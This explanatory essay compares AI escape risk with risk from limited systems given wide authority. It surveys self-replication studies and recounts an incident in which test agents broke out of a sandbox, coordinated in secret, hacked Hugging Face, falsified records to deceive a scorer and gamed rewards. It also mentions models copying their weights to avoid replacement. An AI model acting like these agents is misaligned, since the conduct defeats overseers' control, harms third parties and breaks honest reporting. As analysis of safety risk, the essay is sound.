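# An AI that expands its own influence compared with a limited AI given wide authority

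## The two risks and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial intelligence could contribute to a global catastrophe in at least two ways. A highly capable system could gain influence that nobody gave it and nobody can take back. Or people could put a less capable system in charge of something vital, and the system or their supervision of it could fail. The first idea comes mainly from computer scientists and philosophers who thought about very intelligent machines, while the second owes more to engineers and sociologists who study accidents.

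A software company tests its products with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. Testing needs machines, so the agent can use the company's cloud account. It opens more accounts, copies itself onto rented servers, and pays for further servers with money it earns from small programming jobs it finds online. Eventually an engineer notices the bills and cancels the agent's credentials. This stops the original agent, but the copies keep running because nobody at the company knows their account names.

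In the other case, a supplier sells one forecasting model to forty electricity grid operators. The operators let the model disconnect districts without asking, since a grid can fail faster than a person can respond. Then the supplier releases an update with a misplaced decimal point. On the next hot evening, the model mistakes an ordinary rise in demand for instability and, within the same hour, cuts power to whole regions served by most of the forty operators. The model has no plan and does not resist being switched off, and any operator could do so once someone works out what is happening. *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), from the business consultancy Gartner, predicts a similar failure by 2028. Gartner cites no incident in support, so the example helps explain the mechanism but does not show how likely such a failure is.

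The software company's trouble illustrates escape risk, the risk that a highly capable AI gains influence its operators did not grant or can no longer withdraw. The blackout illustrates delegated-authority risk, the risk that a limited system does great harm through powers people gave it, because it or the human control over it is flawed. A limited system is an AI or other automated system that is narrow, or not capable enough overall to take and hold power by its own planning. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field of thought. Escape risk does not require superintelligence, since the agent in the example has to be good at only a few things, such as obtaining machines and staying unnoticed. The harm in either case could come from one decisive event or accumulate from many small ones.

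Much of the literature uses the broader phrase "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies it to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report separates an active form, in which a system undermines control, from a passive form, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. Escape risk is close to the active form. Delegated-authority risk overlaps with the passive form, but it also includes harm that occurs before anyone depends on the system. For example, a faulty model running a power grid can black out a region in its first week. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed definition of loss of control. Some authors require a machine more intelligent than people, while others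 require only a sufficiently capable one, and they disagree about whether the loss must be permanent.

An instance is one running copy of a model. A common-cause failure is the failure of many units at once because they share a component, model, update or supplier, as happened to the forty operators. A cascade is a failure that spreads because each failed part adds strain to the parts still working, as when the lines around a disconnected region overload one after another. A fallback is a way to keep a service running with the automated system switched off, such as having control room staff who can still balance the grid by hand.

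### Two meanings of flawed control

A control flaw can be in a system's decision logic or in how people supervise and correct it. The misplaced decimal point is an easily understood fault of logic, but training can produce less obvious ones. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. This is a case of misalignment, a difference between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The agent was a small program with no prospect of taking power over anything, so misalignment is not a reliable sign of escape risk.

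Stix and colleagues use the term "pure malfunction" only for failures that are not misalignment. They argue that such malfunctions would still happen occasionally even if researchers completely solved alignment, because they are hard to rule out in advance. Their argument concerns highly advanced systems, but it seems to apply at least as strongly to a forecasting model. If it is right, success in alignment research would remove much of the escape risk but only part of the delegated-authority risk.

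Supervision can fail even when the model has no defect. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists eight hazardous states that could lead to serious losses, and all eight concern the arrangements around an AI. An AI may hold permissions that its task does not require, or act faster than its overseers can notice and step in. Staff may use its outputs in their work without independent checks. Automated components may filter the monitoring data before anyone sees it. The grid operators in the example accepted one of these hazards when they let a model act faster than they could.

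People can also supervise diligently while misunderstanding what they supervise. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) borrows a method from accident research, in which analysts ask how each controller in an organisation could issue an unsafe command. One cause it lists is a faulty "process model", meaning the controller's understanding of what it controls. Suppose a manager sets an AI's access, but the AI understands the whole arrangement better. The AI may depart from the manager's instruction because it has found another way to satisfy a safety rule, or because the instruction itself would have broken the rule. In the second case, the fault lies with the manager. The list is preliminary and gives no frequencies, but it shows that an investigator cannot locate the flaw from disobedience alone.

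### Capability, authority, access and reach

Discussions of dangerous AI often conflate four properties that can vary separately. Capability is what a system can do when it has the means. Authority is what people permit it to decide and do without further approval. Access is the tools, networks, accounts and machines it can use, with or without permission. Reach is the number of people, sites or processes its actions affect. The forecasting model has the same authority at each operator whether the supplier sells one copy or forty, but its reach is much greater with forty.

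People confer authority by delegating. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a sequence of decisions that hands over a task, transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, and specifies roles and boundaries. In practice, people can transfer authority alone, as when an operator lets a model cut supply without settling who answers for a wrong cut.

Real incidents show why the four properties need separate names. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 documented failures of deployed AI agents and opens with three of them. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot spent two hours declaring its love to a journalist, who could have closed the window at any time. In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it afterwards. The third case, also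 from 2025, began when Amazon's agent Kiro received a bug to repair. Kiro worked with the high-level permissions of an engineer and skipped the rule that two people must approve any change to a live system. A cloud service in mainland China went down for about thirteen hours as a result. Kiro had authority only to fix a bug, but it had the engineer's access, and its reach included customers who had never dealt with it.

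Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the three cases to how much each system was free to do on its own, not to its capability. This is slightly overstated, because the chatbot of 2023 could probably not have taken a cloud service offline even with permission. Their broader finding is more secure. All twelve types of failure in the study occurred at both low and high autonomy, and higher autonomy changed how far the damage spread and whether anyone could undo it. The study draws on two public collections of incidents, which depend heavily on what journalists report. A check of 280 records outside the original search found 23 that belonged in the study, which implies that about 230 are missing. The study can therefore show that a type of failure occurs, but not how often.

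Setting capability against authority gives four combinations.

| | Narrow authority | Wide authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited capability** | A program that scans and transliterates old documents in a military archive | A forecasting model that can cut supply to whole regions at forty grid operators |
| **High capability** | A leading language model that answers questions and has no tools | A leading agent that can open cloud accounts, manage credentials and spend money |

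Delegated-authority risk belongs to the forecasting model's cell, and escape risk belongs to the whole bottom row. Escape risk is most direct for the agent with cloud accounts, but the model without tools also carries it, because people act on the text it produces and its authority may not stay narrow. A system in the top row moves from left to right only when people move it, while one in the bottom row might also move itself. The agent with cloud accounts can also simply malfunction, as less capable systems can.

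How much attention each cell deserves depends partly on what sort of AI people build. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent doubts that a single superintelligent AI will emerge within the next five years. The respondent thinks it more likely that narrow systems will multiply, each pursuing a goal such as maximising profit or managing a power grid. This is one expert's opinion, and both kinds of system could spread at once.

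### What the place of deployment adds

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for an active loss of control. The system must have sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that offers the opportunity. Delegated-authority risk requires much less. The forecasting model has no exceptional capability and no inclination to undermine anybody, so the risk depends almost entirely on where the operators have deployed it.

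The report divides that setting into three factors. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, and it is high for energy grids, financial systems and cloud platforms. Access covers the resources and channels through which the AI can affect the world, such as an internet connection or a link to other software. Permissions, which together make up the AI's authority, are its authorisations to take specific actions, such as running code, starting a payment or opening an account. These factors affect both risks, but in different ways. High criticality makes an error by the forecasting model more damaging. Unlike a customer-service chatbot, an agent with access to cloud infrastructure may be able to create new computing resources or copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

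Stix and colleagues use three similar terms: deployment context, affordances and permissions. They use "deployment context" to mean an environment together with a use. Scanning an archive and selecting targets are both military uses of AI, but only selecting targets is high-stakes. They add that a malfunction in a high-stakes context is likely to have worse consequences, though it is not necessarily more likely to happen.

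An affordance, in their account, is a resource or opportunity in an AI's surroundings through which it can affect the world. The idea is close to access. Capability limits what a system could do, and affordances help determine how much of that it can do in practice. Permissions limit what it may do with its affordances. For example, an AI might be able to open a social media site and read posts without having permission to publish. It might also have permission to publish but no connection to the site, in which case the permission has no effect until somebody provides a connection.

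In one of their examples, an AI that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. Some affordances can therefore be used to get more affordances. A switch that disconnects a district is dangerous in a different way, because even repeated use gives the AI no new affordances.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates intelligence from authority for related reasons. Recommending an action and executing it are different responsibilities. Permission to execute can change the speed, scope and reversibility of the consequences, and it removes a chance for someone to review the decision first. Review protects people only if the reviewers have the information, competence and time to judge the decision and a practical way to refuse it. Formal authority is also an incomplete measure of influence, since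 a system may have more technical access than it is authorised to use and may sway a person who holds the decision rights. A system of limited intelligence can have major consequences if it is widely deployed or has a critical role, while superhuman test scores do not by themselves establish an existential danger.

They summarise this by writing "effective power" as a function of cognitive capability, autonomy, resources, delegated authority and coordination, given the surrounding institutions and controls. They deliberately leave the function's form open. A higher value on one factor need not mean more risk. For instance, extra resources might go into monitoring.

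### A small model of authority

A cruder formula can make the central difference between the two risks exact. It is an illustration only, and no measurements stand behind it:

*authority next period = authority now + G + S − W*

G is the authority people grant during the period, S is what the system gains for itself, and W is what people withdraw. The sum is correct only if "authority" means every action the system can carry out without anyone's approval, including actions that rely on powers it has taken. Powers it obtains by deceiving the people who grant them count toward S, even though they will be recorded as grants.

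In delegated-authority risk, S is zero, so the AI's authority grows only as fast as people grant it. If they withdraw more than they grant in every period, its authority eventually falls to zero, however large it was at the start.

In escape risk, S is positive and grows with the system's capability and with the authority it already holds. In the simplest version, S is a fixed fraction of present authority, and the fraction is larger for a more capable system. Suppose the fraction is one tenth, people have stopped granting new authority, and they can withdraw at most 5 units per period. A system with 40 units gains 4 and loses 5 in the first period, and it has nothing left after about seventeen periods. A system with 60 units gains 6 and loses 5, so it grows, slowly at first and then faster. At 50 units, gains and withdrawals cancel. If greater capability doubles the fraction to one fifth,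 this threshold drops to 25 units, and the system with 40 units grows instead of shrinking.

In general, the line is at (W − G) divided by the fraction. Early withdrawal therefore matters much more for escape risk than for delegated-authority risk, which has no such line. Continued grants by people also lower the line, so careless delegation can help a capable system cross it.

The model treats authority as a single quantity, which it is not, and assumes that gains are proportional to it, though nobody knows whether they would be. It also assumes that W stays constant, but a capable system might weaken the people or tools that withdraw authority. Finally, the model measures power but does not measure damage. For example, the forecasting model blacks out its regions within a single period, while its authority stays at the level the operators set.

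A zero for S does not guarantee a large W either. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find the system very hard to switch off because there is no workable alternative. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes the same problem among its eight hazards, as dependencies that prevent safe rollback or shutdown. The grid operator can therefore lose control in practice even if the machine does nothing to keep control.

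### Where the two ideas come from

People have long asked why we should expect S to be above zero. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that a machine might act too fast for its owners to interfere, and that they should make very sure its purpose was the one they really wanted. His warning applies to both risks. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, considered the case of high capability in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people could, and that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

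The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so we cannot count on a very intelligent system to have humane aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals. A system that pursues almost any goal over a long period is more likely to succeed if it continues to exist, keeps that goal, improves its abilities and acquires resources. It therefore has a reason to gain authority for itself, even if it is not hostile to people.

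Both theses are weaker than popular accounts suggest. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and leaves open which ones training tends to produce in real systems. Instrumental convergence applies to systems that plan far enough ahead for resources and survival to matter to their plans. It gives no reason to expect a demand forecaster to seek either. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that resources, continued operation and freedom of action could acquire instrumental value for an AI, depending on its objective and constraints, but they deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power or resist intervention. Much of the disagreement about escape risk is about whether developers will build systems that plan this way and have aims that conflict with the developers' own, and whether the constraints on those systems will hold.

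Accident research developed separately, and its theories do not depend on an intelligent machine. The sociologist Charles Perrow, writing after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies are so complex and so tightly connected that serious accidents are bound to happen now and then. The engineer Nancy Leveson later argued that accidents can arise from interactions among parts that each work as designed. AI researchers now draw on both. Stix and colleagues cite Perrow when they describe high-stakes settings as complex, with little time to respond, where a malfunction can quickly cascade. Sienicki and Sienicki add that, in a sufficiently vulnerable network, one consequential action by an AI could start failures that continue through existing connections even if the AI does not stay active.

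## How an AI could spread and gain resources without permission

In the small model of authority, S stood for whatever a system gains for itself. A system could raise S by running copies of itself on outside computers, obtaining money or computing power, breaking into other people's machines, or speeding up the research that produces better AI. These methods can also support one another. Copies can earn money to rent machines for more copies, and the system can get machines without paying by breaking into them.

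### Copies on outside computers

To run outside its developer's control, a system needs its weights, a computer with enough memory to hold them, and a harness, the software that lets a model issue commands and read the results. Making copies of itself would give the system some protection from shutdown, because anyone who wants to stop it must find every copy. Getting the weights is the first obstacle, because those of the leading commercial models stay on their developers' servers, and an agent that uses such a model through a paid interface cannot copy them. The agent could start a second agent elsewhere that uses the same interface, but the developer could cut off both at once. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, can run without access to its developer's servers.

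Hardware is the other obstacle to an AI spreading. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argues in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) that the most capable current models need massive data centres just to run, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a benchmark called RepliBench to measure the skills an AI would need to spread on its own. The benchmark covers obtaining resources, copying out model weights, installing a model on new hardware and persisting there. In an early round, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 families of tasks when a single success in ten attempts was enough for credit. That standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds in only 7%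 of independent attempts would still succeed at least once in ten about half the time.

Success on AISI's self-replication evaluations rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, whose RepliBench results date from the third quarter of 2025, says the improvement appeared only in controlled, simplified environments. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. Scores on separate components can also overstate a model's ability to complete the whole process. If replication takes four independent steps and a model succeeds at each one 60% of the time, it completes all four in about 13% of attempts.

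In a newer study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence by telling agents to break into a prepared server and install a working copy of a model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47 runs (19%). The smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 (33%) and needed only one data-centre processor. This weakens Thickstun's objection, though only for models some way below the best.

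Commercial models could not send their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so its rate falls to about 15% if refusals count as failures.

In another test, the researchers gave one instruction to one Qwen agent on a server in Canada. After 2 hours and 41 minutes, there were working copies in the United States, Finland and India. The copies spread in a chain, each breaking into the next server without human help. The last copy was still able to continue when the researchers stopped the experiment.

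All the servers were easy targets, each with one flaw of a common type and no further defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compares such environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He expects the outcome to look far less frightening in a real company with even moderate monitoring. The study shows that the sequence works from end to end when nobody is trying to stop it, which agrees with AISI's caveat more than it contradicts it.

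The study also did not test whether agents would choose to replicate, since the researchers ordered them to. AISI had seen no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which over half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure, and others in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights when told that they would be replaced. These results do not really conflict with AISI's, because the experimenters had built those situations to see whether the behaviour would appear. They suggest that an agent might copy itself to complete some task without having any general drive to spread.

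Developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but had dropped that trigger by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer delays a release.

### Money and computing power

An agent that cannot steal hardware could rent it. It would need to sell work, receive payment, and find a cloud provider that accepts it as a customer. A rented machine is also a better hiding place than a stolen one, whose owner may notice the extra load. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, says in Gulf News that a developer can no longer unplug an agent once it runs on processors that it pays for, or that somebody else pays for without knowing it is there. He says the agent could then look for more money, such as Bitcoin, or hack more machines.

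Identity checks seem to stop AI agents from opening accounts at least sometimes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents spent part of a day in July 2026 trying to open accounts at Hugging Face. The site rejected some of them as bots, and OpenAI had not seen any of them succeed. The next day, the same agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. For these agents, posing as a legitimate customer was harder than using credentials that real customers had left exposed.

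### When copies multiply faster than people remove them

Whether a population of copies spreads or dies out depends on two rates. Let b be the number of new copies that each copy starts per day, and d the rate at which people remove copies, which is one divided by a copy's average life in days. The population grows at the rate

*r = b − d*

and after t days its size is

*N(t) = N(0) × e^(rt)*

As an invented example, suppose each copy earns $10 a day more than it costs to run, and starting a new copy costs $100. Each copy can then pay for a new one every 10 days, so the daily birth rate b is 0.10. If copies last 8 days on average, the daily death rate d is 0.125 and the growth rate r, which is b − d, is −0.025. The population halves about every 28 days and eventually dies out. If copies last 20 days on average, d is 0.05 and r is +0.05. The population then doubles about every 14 days, and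 10 copies become 10 million in about 276 days.

The population grows only if copies last more than ten days on average, which is how long a copy takes to earn the cost of starting another. Defenders therefore don't have to find every copy at once, as long as they find the average copy before it has paid for a replacement. They can also raise the threshold. If stricter identity checks increased the start-up cost to $250, a copy would need 25 days to pay for a successor, and a population whose copies last 20 days on average would shrink.

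In the earlier model of authority, people could withdraw only a fixed amount per period, so a large enough system gained authority faster than they could withdraw it. Here, removal rises in proportion to the number of copies, so that number doesn't affect whether the population grows or shrinks. Real defenders probably fall somewhere between the two models. Software can remove copies automatically once someone knows what to look for, but a company has a limited number of investigators.

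Luck matters while the population is small. If copies start successors and disappear at random at the rates in the 20-day example, the line descending from a single copy has a one-in-two chance of dying out. With ten copies, the chance that all their lines die out is about one in a thousand. A small leak might die out even when conditions favour growth, so its failure does not show that the next one will also fail.

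The model leaves out several things that would slow the growth. Spare machines would run out well before there were ten million copies. Earnings would also fall as copies competed for the same work. If the daily surplus dropped from $10 to $5, b would fall to 0.05 and growth would stop even at a mean life of 20 days. Defence would also improve, because copies of the same AI are likely to share behaviour that makes them easier to detect. If defenders cut the mean life from 20 days to 8 on day 100, when there are about 1,500 copies, the population would start to shrink but would take roughly another 290 days to fall below one.

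Other omitted factors could help copies spread. Copies might learn to hide better, or steal their hardware and so reduce the start-up cost to almost nothing. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* mentions a public simulator of a worst-case spread. Any such simulation needs values for b and d on the open internet, which laboratory tests on undefended servers cannot supply.

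### Breaking into other systems

A break-in requires an unrepaired flaw or an exposed credential. It can yield machines, data and more credentials, which make the next break-in easier. Defenders can counter this by repairing flaws, monitoring their systems and promptly cancelling stolen credentials, but some can act much faster than others. Gulf News points out that a company such as Google can strengthen its defences against such attacks, while schools, hospitals and water treatment works may take years to do the same.

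The replication study gives a rough idea of how much hacking could add to b. At the third server in its controlled chain tests, copies succeeded in 6% of runs, or about 17 attempts per new copy. If failed attempts take little effort and nobody notices them, the low success rate is a small obstacle. If each failure risks setting off an alarm, failures also raise d. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about an AI spreading on its own than about criminals using agents to automate familiar techniques. Those agents would use the same tools as an AI spreading on its own, but would pursue the criminals' aims.

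### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. They ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

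The first signs came in May, when agents in training whose tasks depended on files they could not reach began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed part of this around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the store, and investigators found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, closed the routes it had found and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

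On 8 July an agent with an impossible task started a new message board. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. By their count, roughly 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Some agents acted as coordinators and handed out work. Others ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but would give the other agents useful information.

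On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. The next day agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents eventually took part in the attack. In under 13 hours they went from a single compromised process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

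Hugging Face detected the attack days before OpenAI did. The language model that Hugging Face uses to sort its security alerts flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to autonomous AI agents but does not identify the model behind them. OpenAI got in touch the following day, as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, an alert notified OpenAI of agents inside its own network. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two events. It told the public on 21 July, ten days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines.

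The alert of 19 July concerned new activity as well as leftovers from the first attack. Agents running on a different internal model had found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and had used them to regain administrator access. They then gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. Later agents were thus able to use what earlier ones had gained without any model having to copy itself, a possibility the growth model does not include.

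The agents did modest damage for such wide access. They ran code in 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing units, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for several internal services. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem to relate to the tests they were taking (Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or published software. The agents also used accounts and machines belonging to customers of two other companies as staging posts. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It could do so because the models behind the agents still ran on its own systems. It would not have this control over an AI that had copied its weights elsewhere.

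#### What the agents were after

OpenAI explains the attack as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn a good score without doing the task as its designers intended. On this account, the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Many had reason to look for solutions instead of working them out. The 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

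METR gives a different motive, saying the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They already knew how to generate correct answers. But after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to examine the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

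METR's version is probably the better guide to motive, since it is based on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. But the investigators could read only a small part of the material and left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They acknowledge that the model made errors and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information, although METR found no important omissions beyond those it notes in the text.

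The agents understood that the attack was outside their task. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw, and they often acknowledged this limit in their reasoning before exceeding it. At least 7% of the transcripts contain falsified records of commands, apparently all small tests of a way to deceive the automated scorer. METR saw no case in which the agents' stated aim was to deceive people.

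The incident looks like a small instance of instrumental convergence. The agents' final goal was a test score, and to pursue it they acquired internet access, credentials and control of other people's servers. A less dramatic explanation is that they may have been repeating a habit that training had rewarded, though the effect on Hugging Face was much the same either way. OpenAI found cases in which the research model had earned reward for probing its surroundings in unintended ways, and this behaviour became more common over the course of a training run.

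The attack was not unique. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had disclosed agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. OpenAI separately disclosed that some of its agents had used a public wiki as a message board. These reports show that the behaviour is not limited to one developer, but they don't show how often it occurs, because they leave out the runs without incidents.

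### The botnet forecast and its critics

In a September 2026 essay urging the industry to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He described a botnet, a network of AI agents linked by malicious software, that could cause billions of dollars in damage, and pointed to the attack on Hugging Face. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had already called that attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

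Several specialists who spoke to Gulf News gave a more ordinary explanation of the attack. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called it an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the sandboxes were extremely lax and the agents did exactly what they were trained to do. Thickstun thought an AI takeover of the internet was unlikely anytime soon.

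The charge of negligence has good support in OpenAI's own chronology, which records warnings in May and June and the decision to resume testing on 7 July. But negligence explains only part of what happened. The agents also found flaws in widely used software that its makers did not know about, and lax supervision does not give a system that ability. Misra is right that training had rewarded much of this behaviour. The agents had been explicitly told not to do it, though, so "what they were trained to do" differed from what anyone had asked them to do, which is misalignment in the ordinary sense of the word.

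An incident can result from negligence and still be dangerous. Schneier asks how the attack differs from the Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that a student released as an experiment and that disabled thousands of computers. The worm had no intelligence. It spread because it copied itself far faster than anyone could remove it. Carelessness played a part in both incidents.

For Amodei's forecast to come true, that same condition would have to hold on today's internet, where removal is faster and copies of a capable model are far larger than a worm. The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that agents can break in and coordinate, and the replication study shows that smaller models can copy themselves onto poorly defended targets. There is much less evidence that such copies could survive once defenders were looking for them, since Hugging Face locked its attackers out within about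 two days. The test conditions were also unusual. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its ordinary products could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about well-run products, but not about an open-weight model whose user leaves such protections out. The forecast's window runs from about March to September 2027, which seems too soon for a population of copies that could keep itself going against active opposition, though the attack makes the idea hard to dismiss outright.

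### Speeding up AI research

The last channel is the developer's own laboratory. An AI that contributes to AI research needs access to code, computing power for experiments, and some influence over what the laboratory trains next. Its work could produce a more capable successor, which may find all the other channels easier to use. This benefits the present system only if the successor shares its aims, and a misaligned AI would face its own version of the alignment problem in trying to ensure that. This route is also limited because experiments take time and hardware, and people still choose which directions to pursue and which results to believe.

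In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments. Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* quotes the essay's forecast that the current generation of AI may be only one to two years from autonomously building the next. Amodei knows his company's research firsthand, but he also has an interest in how people see its prospects.

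The gains from a feedback loop can level off. Suppose a first improvement makes research 10% faster, and each speed-up leads to another half as large. The gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on add up to about 20%, so research ends up faster but does not keep accelerating. If each speed-up instead leads to one 1.2 times as large, the gains keep growing until something else runs out. The ratio between one gain and the next plays the same role as the ratio of b to d among copies, and the threshold is again one.

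The parts of research that AI cannot yet do also limit how much it can speed up the whole. If it did 80% of the work instantly and the other 20% took as long as before, research would go at most five times as fast. By the time of AISI's report, models had a success rate of over 40% on software tasks that take a person an hour, up from under 5% in late 2023. Software is a large part of AI research, but these tasks are short, and the success rate does not measure judgement about what is worth trying.

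In METR's inquiry, three people used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis to make sense of over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, which they could not have done otherwise. The AI spared them most of the reading, but they had to do a good deal of checking. It once missed a large amount of data, another time invented differences between two datasets, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

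One AI can also shape the next without being good at research or intending anything. OpenAI's research model had trained during the weeks when agents were using an unauthorised message board. Such improvised communication sometimes earned reward, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more likely to think of a message board in July. A security team looking for intruders would have found little at that stage, because the behaviour was entering the model through OpenAI's own training process.

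## How an AI could gain influence through permitted use

Most AI systems spread because people pay to use them, not by breaking into servers or copying themselves to rented ones, which would go beyond what their operators allow. A popular model can answer questions for a billion people and handle work inside thousands of companies, all with permission. This gives the model enormous reach, but it is less obvious that it gives the model influence of its own, meaning that events start to follow the model's aims instead of its users' aims.

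### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity if enough of them ran at once. He calculates that a developer who has just trained the first human-level system would already have the machines to run a great many copies, because training a large model takes far more computing than running it.

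Karnofsky adapts his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing such a system would need. He assumes that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that one copy uses 10^14 operations per second. The computing that went into training could then run a single copy for

*10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds*

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for one year. That many copies would be over a thousand times Google's staff and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thinks the copies could then earn money and rent more machines, and that their number could quickly reach the billions.

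If either input is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the number of copies. Karnofsky's running cost is about a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his training figure is about ten times what the report expects to be available in 2036. The report's central running cost would give 30 million copies. If the developer also had only a tenth of the computing, there would be 3 million, which would be a huge workforce for a company but a small population for a country. Karnofsky's estimate could also be too low, since he notes that the report's central assumptions together give a higher number than his, though at a later date.

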